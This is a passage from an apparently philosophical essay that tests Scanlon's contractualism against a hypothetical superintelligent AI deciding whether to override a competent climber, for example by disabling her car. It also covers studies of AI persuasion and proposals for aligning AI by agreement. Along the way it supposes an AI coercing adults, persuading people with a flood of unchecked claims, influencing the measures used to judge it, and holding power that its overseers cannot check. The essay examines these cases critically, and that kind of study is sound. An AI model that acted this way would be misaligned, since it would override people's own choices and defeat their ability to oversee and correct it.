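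Suppose the AI can produce 100 alone, humans can produce 10 alone, and together they can produce 130. Each side claims the whole surplus of 20, so the AI claims 120 and the humans claim 30. If they split the surplus equally, the AI gets 110, the humans get 20, and each side's relative concession is one half. Any other split would raise one side's concession above that. Now suppose the AI improves until it can produce 1,000 alone, and together they can produce only 1,010, the sum of what they produce separately. There is then no surplus to bargain over, each side's claim equals what it can produce alone, and the formula for relative concession gives zero divided by zero. Suikkanen notes that Gauthier's theory already gives very little to people who can't contribute much, such as those with severe disabilities.

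A benevolent AI would look after humans anyway. But on both theories, its good will gives it a reason to keep the climber alive, and she gets a say only if the AI thinks having one is good for her.

Scanlon contrasts his view with the political philosopher Gerald Gaus's. Gaus holds that a rule is justified only if every citizen has reason, by her own standards, to prefer it to no rule at all. On that view, other people's reasons matter to a citizen only if she happens to care about them or they are likely to affect her. So one person who thinks the poor are undeserving can block a duty to help them. Scanlon says that Gauthier's theory has the same feature. A superintelligence that would lose nothing by having no rules could block all of them. In Scanlon's own version, each party must weigh everyone else's reasons, whether or not it cares about those people or has anything to fear from them.

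Hieronymi, in *Of Metaethics and Motivation*, describes Scanlon's parties as people in symmetrical positions, each with a veto. The climber has a veto if her reason for rejecting a rule is good enough, even if the AI can ignore her. Future people are in much the same position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they can do nothing to us or for us, yet it makes sense to ask whether the victims of a future radiation leak could reasonably reject a principle that lets us build the power plant.

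Scanlon's contractualism rests on the value of beings who can assess reasons, and on giving similar reasons the same importance whoever has them. Hume could object that this assumes the equality he thought had to exist before justice could apply. Scanlon accepts that giving people's reasons equal importance is plausibly a moral condition. He replies that a theory without it is a poor account of respect, since it lets some people dismiss the needs of others they think unworthy.

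Unequal power still affects the test, but in the weaker party's favor. Someone who could sue her guardian or move away has some security even under a bad rule. The climber can do neither, so she is secure only if the AI accepts a rule that protects her. This gives her a stronger reason to want such a rule.

### Are humans like children to a superintelligence?

Scanlon limits this part of morality to rational beings, because only they can have reason to accept or reject a standard. He thinks that the suffering of other animals also gives us moral reasons, but he has no account of that part of morality. The philosopher Nicholas Southwood bases his version of contractualism on what "we" would agree to, where "we" includes only deliberatively competent humans. That would exclude a superintelligence. Scanlon's limit doesn't mention species, so it includes any AI that can assess reasons, as well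 as the climber.

A morality limited to those who can object to principles has trouble accounting for animals. Suikkanen sets out an argument that nobody has a reason to do something she can't do. On this argument, a dog has no reason to reject a principle that lets people boil it alive for fun, because it can't object to principles. Dog lovers could reject the principle because it would upset them, but most people think the dog matters in its own right. In 1998 Scanlon suggested that a trustee could object on an animal's behalf. Utilitarians find this too indirect, since the dog's pain seems enough to explain why boiling it is wrong.

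A paternalist could try to extend trusteeship to adults. Parents decide whether to vaccinate their two-year-old by asking what someone looking after her interests would say, not by justifying the vaccination to her, and they hold her still if she resists. The gap between a superintelligence and the climber may be wider than the one between a parent and a toddler. So perhaps the climber should have a trustee too, who would ask the AI to disable her car.

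This argument is wrong about why the toddler needs a trustee. She needs one because she can't assess reasons, whatever the gap between her and the person looking after her. If a twelve-year-old is babysitting her, the gap is much smaller, but she still can't weigh a sore arm against measles. If her mother is a genius, the gap is larger, but she needs a trustee no more than other toddlers do, and the genius's adult neighbour doesn't need one at all. The ability to assess reasons is a fixed threshold that also determines who is competent, and the climber is above it.

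The analogy is more plausible for particular subjects. A seven-year-old can judge whether her brother got more cake but can't judge a mortgage, and some of a superintelligence's reasons might be beyond every human in the same way. Trustees may be useful in those cases, if the AI really can't explain them. But the climber's case is different, because she can understand that a layer of snow is likely to give way under her.

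Even if the climber had a trustee, the trustee might not ask for the car to be disabled. A trustee has to put forward the reasons of the person she represents. A toddler has little reason to want to decide for herself whether to be vaccinated, but the climber has strong reasons to want to decide about the climb. The trustee would have to weigh these reasons against the climber's death, as the climber already did, and would only be substituting her own judgement for the climber's. It is also hard to say who should be the trustee. Probably only another superintelligence could judge the climb much better than the climber, and if the AI appointed itself, it would be answering objections that it had raised.

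Trustees are more useful for infants and people with advanced dementia, who can't assess the relevant reasons and whom Rule 3 doesn't cover. An AI that cares for them should have to justify its conduct to someone who can speak for them, such as a daughter who has known her father for fifty years.

### Higher moral status

Most people think that persons have a higher moral status than mice. If there are further levels, a superintelligence might have a higher status than persons. The philosopher Allen Buchanan, writing about enhanced humans in 2009, defended the view that personhood is a threshold. On this view, anyone with the capacities that make someone a person has full moral status, and having more of them doesn't raise it, just as a point at the centre of a circle is no more inside it than a point near the edge.

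Thomas Douglas replied in 2013 that Buchanan had not ruled out a higher moral status. If persons rank above mice because of their mental capacities, a large enough increase in those capacities might produce beings who rank above persons. Any difficulty we have in imagining such a status is weak evidence against it, because mice can't imagine ours.

A contractualist has some reason to put the threshold at the ability to assess reasons, apart from the convenient fact that humans meet it. A being with this ability can ask for a justification and judge it, which a mouse can't do. Superintelligences might have a further relationship with one another that humans couldn't enter, and might owe one another more because of it. But the climber could ask for the AI's reasons and assess them, so the AI would still owe her a justification. This only partly answers Douglas, because it doesn't show that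 the AI's interests would count no more than hers when they conflicted.

Scanlon's test doesn't allow a superintelligence's interests to count for more just because they are the AI's. A human could reasonably reject a rule that counted her pain half as much as an equal pain in a machine. The AI might still win many conflicts without any higher status, because it might have more to lose. If one rule would take a million years of good life from the AI and the alternative would take forty from a human, the AI would have a much stronger objection.

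In a purely paternalistic case, however, the AI's status makes little difference, because the climber bears the losses whether or not the AI intervenes. A higher status might give the AI's own interests more weight, but it would not give more weight to the AI's opinion about what is good for her.

### What the superintelligence has at stake

So far we have assumed that the AI loses nothing by letting the climber go. Whether that is right depends on what kind of thing the AI is. A system might assess reasons better than anyone even if nothing could go well or badly for it. Such a system could still wrong the climber, because it could understand what it owed her and fail to do it, but it would have no objection of its own to any rule.

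Suppose instead that the AI has a life that can go well or badly, and is fond of the climber. Under a rule that lets it only warn her, it has to watch her die when it could easily have saved her. Suikkanen notes that contractualists can count the pain someone feels at another person's suffering as a burden on them too, though usually a smaller one than the suffering itself. The AI could object to the rule on this ground. But if such objections were enough, anyone who cared about us deeply could control what we did, and parents could stop their adult children from climbing mountains. People have strong reasons to reject that. Letting the AI intervene because of its distress would be even worse, because its designers could choose how much it grieves.

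Some versions of contractualism also count the burden of doing what a rule requires. Suikkanen describes one in which having to kill an innocent person is a serious burden in itself. An AI might find it a burden to stand by while someone died, but it might also find it a burden to hold down a woman who was struggling to leave.

Helping people could burden the AI much more than leaving them alone. If it had to warn, remind and advise billions of people, small efforts could add up to a heavy load. The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford, whom Scanlon quotes, argues that comparing individual objections leads to an extremely demanding duty to help people in need. Scanlon limits such duties partly by pointing out, as in the case of Grey's organ, that each of us may have to give help as well as receive it. Humans have no such reason to moderate their demands on a superintelligence, since they would nearly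 always be the ones receiving help. If the AI has projects of its own, it could reasonably object to being on call forever, and people might have to do without some of the help that seems to take almost no effort.

If the AI is only an instrument, the rule applies to the people who run it, and we test it by comparing their reasons with the climber's. Suppose an insurance company runs the AI and saves money whenever a climber stays at home. Stopping her to save money is not paternalism, and the saving is a weak reason to override her control over her own life. If the company stops her for her own good, it can't easily claim to know better than she does, because she and its managers got the same forecast from the AI, and they differ from her mainly in controlling it.

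The climber could also object if the managers exempted themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a lawn that will survive as long as 90% of people keep off it, and a rule that lets only a privileged racial minority walk on it. Everyone else can object that this rule is unfair, even if the rule they want would keep everybody off the grass. Managers who climbed in winter while their machine stopped everyone else would be treating their control of the machine as a reason to have more freedom, which is no better a reason than race.

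### Why should a superintelligence accept these standards?

A superintelligence could agree that a rule passes the contractualist test and still ask why it should follow the rule. Scanlon distinguishes the question of content, which is what morality requires, from the question of acceptance, which is why anyone should treat its requirements as normally overriding. Elizabeth Anscombe thought that the idea of a moral law becomes empty once people stop believing in a divine lawgiver. Jeremy Bentham thought that words like "ought" have meaning only if they refer to utility. Scanlon agrees with both that the question of acceptance needs an answer. He answers that standards we can justify by taking everyone's reasons into account give us a way of living with others that we have good reason to accept.

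Some of the reasons people have for living by principles they can justify to others would not apply to an AI that needs nobody. James Lenman, whose account Suikkanen summarises, points out that people who follow such principles earn trust and benefit from cooperation, while others avoid those who don't. A self-sufficient AI would lose little if people avoided it. Philip Pettit's explanation is that we shrink from the gaze of someone to whom we can't justify what we have done, which an AI might or might not do.

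Scanlon's answer doesn't depend on purely self-interested reasons, such as avoiding ostracism, which he thinks are the wrong kind of reasons for doing what is right. He distinguishes a narrow sense of a person's good, which includes only what benefits her, from a broad sense, which includes everything she has reason to want, such as the end of a famine in a country she will never visit. When he says that living with others on justifiable terms is good for everyone, he means good in the broad sense. So an AI that needs nobody could have reason to want to treat people justifiably, just as a hermit who needs nobody has reason to want the famine to end.

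Part of that reason is the effect on the climber. Philippa Foot distinguished the harm someone does to us from the further evil of knowing that others have disregarded our sound objections to it. If the AI ignores a sound objection from the climber, she suffers both, no matter how little the AI needs her.

It is harder to say whether the AI lives with humans in the relevant sense. If it left for another star and never dealt with us again, we might share no life with it for these standards to govern. But an AI that watches the snow, answers people's questions and can disable their cars is closely involved in their lives. The relationship Scanlon values is also one of mutual recognition. Humans could recognise the AI as answerable to them, and respect its claims if it has any, but they could do little else for it. It is unclear how much reason the AI has to want such a one-sided relationship.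 Scanlon has no deeper argument for an AI that denies having any reason to want it. He finds Kant's attempt to base morality on rational agency unconvincing, and he calls claims about reasons the bedrock on which we must stand, or perhaps the "shifting sand".

Hieronymi thinks a moral theory doesn't need such an argument. She quotes a 1982 article in which Scanlon says it makes sense for a moral requirement to apply to someone even if complying would satisfy none of her desires and serve none of her interests. The theory has to explain the importance of moral reasons to people who already care about morality. If that is right, the AI's duties to the climber don't lapse because it doesn't need her or care about her objections. But the AI may fail to do its duty, and there is no guarantee that the theory's explanation will motivate it.

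A benevolent AI cares what happens to the climber, but it might be a utilitarian. A utilitarian would regret her death and count her objection to being stopped as one more negative in the total. To accept Scanlon's standards, the AI would also have to care whether it could justify its conduct to her, which is different from wanting her to be well.

The question of acceptance applies to humans too, because Scanlon asks whether people have sufficient reason to accept moral standards as limits on what they can demand of others. Suppose the climber's brother begs the AI to stop her, but it only delays her for two weeks, and she then climbs and dies. He would have to accept that he couldn't demand more than the delay. The AI could tell him that, in following its rule, it took his sister's reasons as seriously as anyone else's, and that the same rule protects his own choices. Whether that gives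 him sufficient reason to accept her death depends on whether the rule was right to give so much weight to her own decision.

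## Who judges what is reasonable when one party reasons far better

The climber's brother may hate the AI's reasons for letting her go, but he can follow them. Suppose instead that the AI disables the climber's car while she is packing for a weekend at the seaside with a friend. It tells her that the trip would do her grave harm, and that she could not reasonably reject a rule that lets it stop her. When she asks why, it answers that no human could follow the explanation.

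Contractualism gives nobody the role of judging whether a rejection is reasonable. For Scanlon, the answer depends on how people's reasons compare, and anyone can misjudge that comparison. Humans usually argue about such questions with others who reason about as well as they do. A superintelligence would reason much better, at least where the answer depends on many facts or a long chain of inference, so its opinion would be strong evidence. Whether that opinion can justify an intervention, such as disabling someone's car, depends on which reasons we count.

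### Three readings of the test

A *factual* reading of "could not reasonably reject" counts every reason people have, whether or not anyone knows about it. A *present* reading counts only the reasons people can understand now. An *assisted* reading also counts reasons they could understand with help, such as lessons, a diagram or a few months to think.

| Reading | May the AI disable the car? | Main difficulty |
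| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual | Yes, if what it says is true | The climber cannot tell a good justification from a bad one |
| Present | No | People lose the protection of reasons they have not yet grasped |
| Assisted | No, if the explanation really is beyond her | A clever enough helper can produce agreement without understanding |

The factual reading fits most of what contractualists say. Suikkanen's modest people have reasons to reject bad treatment, but they never raise them, and some may not even see them. Someone in a house filling with an odourless gas has a reason to leave, even though she doesn't know about the gas. On this reading, the climber's failure to understand the AI does not change what reasons the climber has.

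But it is then hard to say in what sense the AI has justified itself *to* the climber. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when someone follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, the other person can be said to have authorised that principle. The climber cannot assess the AI's justification and can only decide whether to believe that the AI has one.

The present reading protects her weekend, but it would leave people with no objection if they grew up believing that they ought to take orders and cannot yet understand why they have reason to object. It would also remove reasons for helping people. Ben-Moshe mentions a person who cares about her health but is so prone to statistical errors that she will never see that a certain treatment is good for her. Her trouble with statistics hardly takes away her reason to want the treatment, even if nobody may force it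 on her.

The assisted reading resolves the case of the people raised to obey, since they could learn why they have reason to object. Its result for the seaside trip depends on why the AI can't explain itself. Rost (2026) distinguishes opaque reasoning from incomprehensible reasoning in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. Reasoning is opaque if people can't inspect it with the tools they have, though better tools might let them. It is incomprehensible if people couldn't follow it even with full access. On the assisted reading, opaque reasons count but incomprehensible ones don't, so if the AI is right that no human could follow its explanation, it must let the climber go.

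As Ben-Moshe reports, the philosopher Bernard Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if she could reach that conclusion by sound deliberation from what already motivates her. If he was right, the factual and assisted readings are close to each other. How close depends on how much cleverer we may imagine her when we say she "could" reach a conclusion. She might be able to follow the AI's explanation with a perfect memory and a thousand years, but not with a month of lessons.

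The helper may also lead her to the right conclusion through faulty reasoning. Ben-Moshe describes a patient who comes to see a treatment as good for her, but only because of a statistical fallacy. She now agrees with her doctor but still doesn't understand why the treatment is good for her. The assisted reading needs a way to distinguish her from a patient who does.

### Whose information?

Scanlon does not clearly choose among these readings in his 1998 book. Adams (2001) quotes a passage in which Scanlon writes that a claim about reasonableness presupposes "a certain body of information and a certain range of reasons", and concerns what those reasons, properly understood, support. This standard allows for limited information but not for limited understanding, so it does not excuse the climber if she has all the relevant facts and fails to put them together.

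Scanlon's formula does not say whose information to use. It asks for "informed" agreement, which suggests that people can't reject a rule out of ignorance. His 2025 example suggests otherwise, since what it is reasonable for someone to believe depends on the information available in her situation. If she can't see a weak layer of snow, it may be reasonable for her to set out but unreasonable for an AI that knows about it to advise her to do so.

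The AI's advantage in reasoning matters less than it seems to, because the test applies to rules rather than individual decisions. To decide whether the AI may hold someone back from an unsafe bridge for a minute, people need to know roughly how often it will act, how often it will be mistaken, and what it is like to be stopped or to fall. They can know or find out these things without knowing which bridges are unsafe. Most of the AI's advantage lies in knowing about particular cases, so it will be far better than people at applying a rule, but much less far ahead in judging whether the rule is acceptable.

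Failing to understand a forecast is also different from failing to understand a reason. People often rely on forecasts they couldn't have made, such as tomorrow's weather. But suppose the AI tells the climber exactly what will happen at the seaside, and neither she nor anyone else can see why it would be bad for her. The AI is then claiming to know better than any human what matters in a human life. The test starts from people's reasons for wanting their lives to go one way or another under a rule. If no human could ever recognise something as a generic reason of this kind, it is doubtful that it could be one.

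Gaus's version of public justification starts from each citizen's own standards, so it avoids the question of what people could understand. As Scanlon reports it, these standards may include any moral views that other people find intelligible. Suppose the climber would prefer no rule to one that lets a machine stop her for reasons she can't follow. If others find that preference intelligible, the rule is not justifiable to her, even if she would think differently if she were cleverer. The AI's unexplained reasons would presumably not count, because other people would not find them intelligible.

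Every citizen has this power, though, so the same argument would block rules that nearly everyone needs. One man who thinks that machines should never touch people could defeat a rule that sends a drone to a climber confused by severe cold. Scanlon's reply to Gaus, about respect for people whose needs others dismiss, applies to the climber. Scanlon admits that the choice between Gaus's idea of justifiability and his own is moral in a broad sense, because it depends on how we have reason to want to live with one another. So a superintelligence could not settle that choice by finding the correct definition of "justify".

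### Is the test redundant if the AI knows every reason?

According to an old objection, contractualism is redundant because we must already know which acts are wrong before we can tell which rules people may reject. The usual reply is that the test excludes appeals to wrongness because wrongness is not something that happens to an individual. A superintelligence suggests a different version of the objection, since it might know every person's reasons and see at once which rule passes the test, without considering each standpoint or comparing them.

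Such an AI might indeed not need the test as a procedure, but the test also defines what makes the AI's answer correct. Similarly, a machine that recognised prime numbers instantly would not make the definition of a prime redundant, because the definition determines whether the machine is right. Two superintelligences with identical knowledge of everybody's reasons could still disagree about the technician in the transmitter room if only one of them added up the viewers' enjoyment, and knowing more about the viewers would not end the disagreement.

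People can also use the test to question an AI that claims to have a justification. The AI should be able to list the standpoints under its rule, the objection a person in each would have, and the alternatives it considered. It can often do this even when it can't explain its forecast. In the seaside case, it could at least say whether it expects the climber to die, to be hurt or to be unhappy, and what she would lose by staying at home. If it won't say even that, she has little more reason to defer to it than to an oracle. Scanlon wants an account of right and wrong to show why people should treat its verdicts as binding, and a verdict whose grounds are wholly hidden gives her no reason to do so.

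Some questions may have no answer, since Scanlon allows that facts about reasons may not be fully determinate. For instance, the reasons for delaying a fatal choice might rule out a delay of an hour or a year but not decide between ten days and three weeks. An AI could claim that there is a determinate answer which only it can see. Scanlon gives some grounds for doubting this, because he thinks we have no clear idea of how strong a reason is apart from judgements about whether it would be sufficient in some choice. The AI would then have more facts than everyone else but would be making the same kind of judgement, with no separate way to detect how strong a reason is.

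When the reasons leave a choice open and it concerns only the climber, the AI's opinion has no better standing than hers. A delay that applies to everyone is different, because someone has to set its length. The duty to help establish a rule that people need applies here. It doesn't determine which of several adequate schemes to adopt, but Scanlon thinks that privately following one of them is no better than doing nothing. An AI that silently adopted a two-week delay would fall short in the same way, even if two weeks was a good choice.

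### Justifying and persuading

Justifying an intervention means showing that the reasons support it, but bad reasons can also persuade someone to accept it. Scanlon quotes Rawls's remark that mutual respect requires people to offer reasons in good faith, believing them to be sound. A benevolent AI might instead use whichever arguments would persuade the climber to stay at home.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how well current AI systems persuade in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They fixed their plans in advance and ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. The human persuaders were laypeople, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. Experts could choose their issues, do research and practise for hours, and they competed for £1,000 bonuses.

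In the first two experiments, a conversation with an AI moved people's attitudes by 13.9 percentage points more than a control conversation did. The debaters fell 6.0 points short of the AI. Debaters then received a coaching tool that let them practise against the same AI and see what it would have written at key moments, but they still fell 4.1 points short. In the third experiment, the canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, fell 5.9 points short. In the fourth, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

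The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to reply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims predicted persuasion very closely (R² = 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect fit), and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well (0.75). These correlations don't show whether each extra claim persuades people a little more or a long list makes a case look strong.

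People in these conversations were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's impression that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

The climber's agreement with the AI is evidence of a good justification only to the extent that she would have withheld it from a bad one. The people in these experiments mostly did not withhold their agreement. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so 37 claims come to roughly one every 23 seconds, too fast for anyone to check. Much of the agreement was also short-lived. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 people five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

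These people were online survey participants talking to strangers in text, and the climber might be harder to convince about her own weekend. But a superintelligence would be much more persuasive than the systems in the study, and it would know her well. For her agreement to count for something, the superintelligence has to make persuasion harder for itself. It could make a few claims at a time, give her the best case against its own view, let her check the facts with other people, and ask her again some weeks later. Slowing down isn't enough by itself, because it gives her time to check the claims but doesn't make them more accurate. She may also reject a sound argument because she dislikes its conclusion, so her disagreement doesn't show that the superintelligence is wrong.

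The assisted reading therefore needs a better sign of understanding than agreement, such as what the climber can do with the explanation. If she has understood why a slope is dangerous, she can say what would make it safe, recognise another slope with the same fault, and notice when the AI gives a reason that doesn't fit.

### A rule for interventions that nobody can check

Suppose that the AI gives up on explaining and follows this rule instead:

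*The AI may override a competent adult's choice whenever her reasons for wanting protection outweigh her reasons for wanting to decide, even if no human can check that they do.*

Suppose also that the superintelligence never misapplies the rule. Each time it stops someone, her reasons in that case favour stopping her on balance. This doesn't show that the rule is acceptable, because people also have reasons that concern living under it. Similarly, White needed an organ more than Grey did, but that single comparison wasn't enough to justify a rule.

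One of those reasons is security. Even an AI that is always right can't provide it if nobody can follow the AI's reasoning. The climber can't tell in advance whether the rule will apply to a winter climb, a job offer or a weekend at the seaside. When the AI does stop her, she learns nothing that would help her avoid being stopped again. If it had told her that the coast road was about to flood, she could have taken the train.

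She also cannot tell whether the AI is keeping to the rule. If it began to stop people for its own convenience, or because of an error in its values, it would give them the same answer it gave her. Security in Scanlon's sense requires a justified belief that the AI accepts this limit, and nobody could have that if only the AI can tell whether it is keeping to the limit. Its past conduct would not justify the belief either, because nobody could check those earlier interventions.

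This argument works even on the factual reading, which counts every reason people have, known or unknown. People can't follow the AI's grounds, and they have reasons to care about that. So a contractualist can accept that the climber has reasons she doesn't know of and still hold that she could reject a rule that lets the AI act on those reasons without any check.

An obvious objection to requiring a check is that it prevents some rescues. Suppose that in one year the AI could save 1,000 people by overriding them, but could give only 980 of them grounds that somebody could check. If it may not act without a check, the other 20 die, and everyone else gains some peace of mind. Under Scanlon's 1998 theory, outcomes are compared one person against another, so it is hard to see how anyone's peace of mind could outweigh a death.

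Other rules would save some of the 20. The AI may still warn people without explaining itself, and someone who knows how rarely it has been wrong may heed the warning. People can also ask in advance, on the terms already set out for such requests, to be stopped on grounds they can't check. This protects those who want it without imposing it on others.

People may also be able to check a justification that no human could have found. The AI might need calculations beyond any human to know that a weak layer lies 40 centimetres down on a particular slope, but the climber can dig there and look. The more often the AI can find evidence that people can check, the fewer rescues the requirement prevents.

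Some people who didn't heed the warning, made no request and could not be shown any evidence will still die. Their objection is very strong, though weaker than if the AI had kept silent, because they had a good opportunity to protect themselves. On the other side, a person could object to having to live, from childhood on, under a power that could interfere with any of her decisions and that nobody could tell apart from an abuse of power. Her objection seems enough to reject the rule as stated, since the rule covers every kind of choice. It is less clearly enough to reject an exception for near-certain death, which would leave most of her decisions alone. Any such exception should permit only the short delay that people may accept for other fatal choices.

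### Experts and authorities

Rost draws on what the political philosopher David Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy, the mistake of inferring that someone has authority over others because she knows more than they do. A cardiologist who knows that her neighbour should stop smoking still has no right to take his cigarettes. The AI makes the same mistake if it treats its forecast as enough to justify interfering with the climber's car. It also needs a rule that people could not reasonably reject, and the rule allowing interventions that people cannot check does not seem to be one.

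Rost illustrates the distinction with *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges use COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether offenders will reoffend, to inform a sentence but not to determine it. Rost points out that this works only while judges can form their own view. If a superintelligence gave advice that nobody could assess and everybody had learned to follow, it might end up in charge without anyone having decided that it should be.

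The other idea is Joseph Raz's service conception of authority. As Rost explains it, an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people comply with reasons that already apply to them. They don't need to understand its reasoning, as long as they can judge its record. This is the best argument for the authority of an AI that can't explain itself. If the climber would follow her own reasons better by obeying the AI than by relying on her own judgement, its authority over her is legitimate.

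Even so, the conception isn't enough to justify the AI's intervention. Some of a person's reasons are reasons to decide for herself, and she can't comply with those by obeying someone else. Following instructions would not have helped Scanlon comply better with his reasons for choosing his wife's present himself. And if the climber ought to obey an order, it doesn't follow that the AI may force her to. Similarly, a patient may have every reason to do as her doctor says, but that doesn't give the doctor a right to tie her down.

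The record is also hard to judge. Rost notes that people can't easily compare the results of the AI's interventions with what would have happened without them. The AI can also foresee how people will measure its performance and influence the measure. If they judge it by how satisfied they are with their lives, it can make them satisfied. They may then need the AI to tell them whether a measure still tracks what they care about.

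The rule that allows a delay but no veto has the unexpected advantage of letting people check the AI's forecasts. Because the AI must let people go after two weeks, others can see what happens to those who still choose to go. If it stopped everyone it expected to die, nobody would find out whether its forecasts had been right. Building a record this way is grim, so the AI should rely as far as possible on forecasts that can be checked without harming anyone, such as predictions about avalanches on empty slopes. No such record is possible for a forecast like "living by the sea will make your life worse in ways you can't understand".

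### Rost's two unsolved problems

Rost writes about government. He imagines a superintelligence with a limited public role, such as checking that states keep to a treaty. It tries to do its job, and humans must renew its mandate at intervals and may override or dissolve it. He judges this arrangement on six conditions: legitimacy, accountability, openness to correction, freedom from domination, limits on its scope, and resilience if it fails. In his view, it fails four of them for structural reasons that would persist however people designed the details. He thinks better institutions might deal with two problems, the AI's tendency to acquire more tasks because it does them so well and the danger of depending on a single system.

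Rost argues that the other two failures call for new theory. One concerns public reason, Rawls's idea that those who hold power must justify it by reasons that all citizens can assess. Rost asks what could count as a justification when citizens can't follow the reasoning. The other concerns domination, which Philip Pettit defines as being subject to someone's uncontrolled capacity to interfere arbitrarily, even if that person never uses it. Citizens normally escape domination by contesting what the powerful do, but it is unclear what contesting would mean against an AI that outperforms them at everything.

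He adds that the usual safeguards of explanation, questioning and replacement would all fail together if nobody could judge the AI's performance. If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its leaders and replace them. Each of these checks works because someone outside the bank can judge its performance independently.

A critic might say that this result was inevitable, since Rost took his conditions from theories of democracy and applied them to something he had defined as beyond human understanding. He replies that the same conditions give mixed results for existing institutions, so they are not designed to fail everything. He also concedes that if the AI's reasoning were merely opaque, the failure of public reason would become a technical problem.

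Contractualism can take the first of the two problems further than Rost does. If people could reasonably reject a broad power to intervene on grounds that nobody can check, then nobody needs to work out what a justification beyond human understanding would look like, because the AI must usually either give grounds that people can check or leave the decision to them. Rost thinks that an AI held to reasoning humans can follow would lose the advantage people wanted it for, but that is true only where a conclusion is as hard to check as it was to find. The example of the climber with her shovel shows that some conclusions are easier to check than to find. Rost himself suggests limiting such an AI to areas where people can judge the outcomes.

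The problem of domination is harder. A rule against uncheckable interventions restricts what the AI is permitted to do without reducing its power to do otherwise. The climber's reasons for wanting security are also reasons for wanting safeguards that would hold even if the AI stopped accepting the rule, but humans may be unable to build any. Rost suggests using several AI systems with different objectives to check one another. That would help her if the systems were unlikely to share errors and had no reason to cooperate against her, but people would still need a way to check both conditions.

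## AI systems designed to reason by agreement

Some researchers want AI systems to decide how to treat people by working out what those people would agree to. Their proposals concern assistants, household robots and software agents, and they have tested parts of these proposals on human volunteers and on language models from 2025. None of the experiments tested a superintelligence or set out to study paternalism, but the proposals are useful here because they turn the idea of agreement into procedures precise enough to apply to the climber's case.

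### From preferences to negotiated norms

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, developed an argument that Tan Zhi-Xuan had sketched two years earlier. They reject the common assumption that an AI should satisfy people's preferences as fully as possible. When many people are involved, that assumption usually leads to a weighted sum,

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x),

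where Uᵢ(x) is how much person i prefers outcome x and wᵢ is the weight she gets. The authors object that comparing preferences across people needs a moral justification that the formula doesn't supply. They also think that no planner could compute the best outcome for all of humanity, and that no developer has an incentive to build an impartially benevolent one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI with norms for its role, negotiated by the people it affects. For example, most users might enjoy a model that writes stories by copying protected work. Adding up preferences would favour such a model, but people could agree to give copyright holders a veto, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest Scanlon's theory could justify. Where people can't actually negotiate, the AI could follow norms that they would hypothetically accept.

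They use "contractualist" to cover contractarians like Gauthier as well as Scanlon, and they give an argument of each kind. The contractarian argument is that self-interested companies and users all gain from agreed limits. The Scanlonian argument is that an AI's standards should be justified to each person on grounds that nobody can reasonably reject. Only the Scanlonian argument would still protect the climber if the AI's owners gained nothing from her cooperation.

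For a general-purpose assistant, the relevant norm is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant knows that some options can't be ranked against each other. It helps the person make an informed choice, without pretending to know which option is better or trying to optimise her life. It would therefore give the climber the forecast and leave the decision to her, as Rule 1 requires. The ideal is less clear about a climber who wants above all to come home but doesn't believe the forecast, because a good assistant also recognises that a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests.

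Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want many AI systems that serve different purposes under different norms. They warn that a single system optimising for everyone's preferences would concentrate immense power. A superintelligence that could stop anyone would raise the same worry.

### Approximating an ideal agreement

An AI may not have the time or information to work out what everyone would agree to. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that the AI approximate the agreement, and spend more effort when the case calls for it. "Resource-rational" means making the best use of limited time, data and computing power.

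Their ideal is the agreement that rational parties would reach with perfect information and unlimited time. Each party joins because she expects to do better than under her best alternative. One way to measure such an agreement is the Nash product, which multiplies together what each person gains compared with having no agreement. If two people gain 3 each, the product is 9. If one gains 5 and the other 1, the total gain is the same but the product is only 5, so the measure favours agreements that benefit everyone.

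An AI can simplify how people bargain, what they bargain about, or both. It can ask people to negotiate, simulate their negotiation, or reuse the result of an earlier one. The bargaining can be about a single case, how much weight each person's welfare should get, or a general rule.

| What the bargain settles | People negotiate | The AI simulates them | The AI reuses a result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
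| One case | A meeting of those affected | Virtual bargaining: what would these people agree to here? | Precedents |
| Weights on people's welfare | A public health body sets priorities | Inferring what weight an action would seem to give each person | Stored weights |
| A general rule | A legislature passes a law | Universalisation: what if everyone felt free to do this? | Stored rules |

The methods towards the top left are usually more accurate but use more resources. To choose one, the AI estimates the Nash product of the arrangement each method would lead to, subtracts a penalty for the resources the method uses, and picks the method with the highest score. Suppose it has to settle a dispute between two neighbours over a hedge. Applying a stored rule would give each neighbour a gain of 2, for a product of 4, and carries a penalty of 1, so it scores 3. Simulating a negotiation would give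 each a gain of 3, for a product of 9, and carries a penalty of 4, so it scores 5 and the AI should choose it. If the simulation would only lead to the same arrangement as the rule, it would score 0 and the AI should apply the rule.

### Where this departs from Scanlon

An agreement that each party joins for her own benefit is closer to Gauthier's theory than to Scanlon's. Levine and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they list reasonable rejection as one of several standards that could replace mutual benefit. They think much of their account would survive the change. The table probably would, since an AI could simulate standpoints and objections as well as bargains. The formula for choosing a method would be harder to keep, because it needs a number for each person's gain, and Scanlon gives no general way to measure different kinds of reasons on a common scale.

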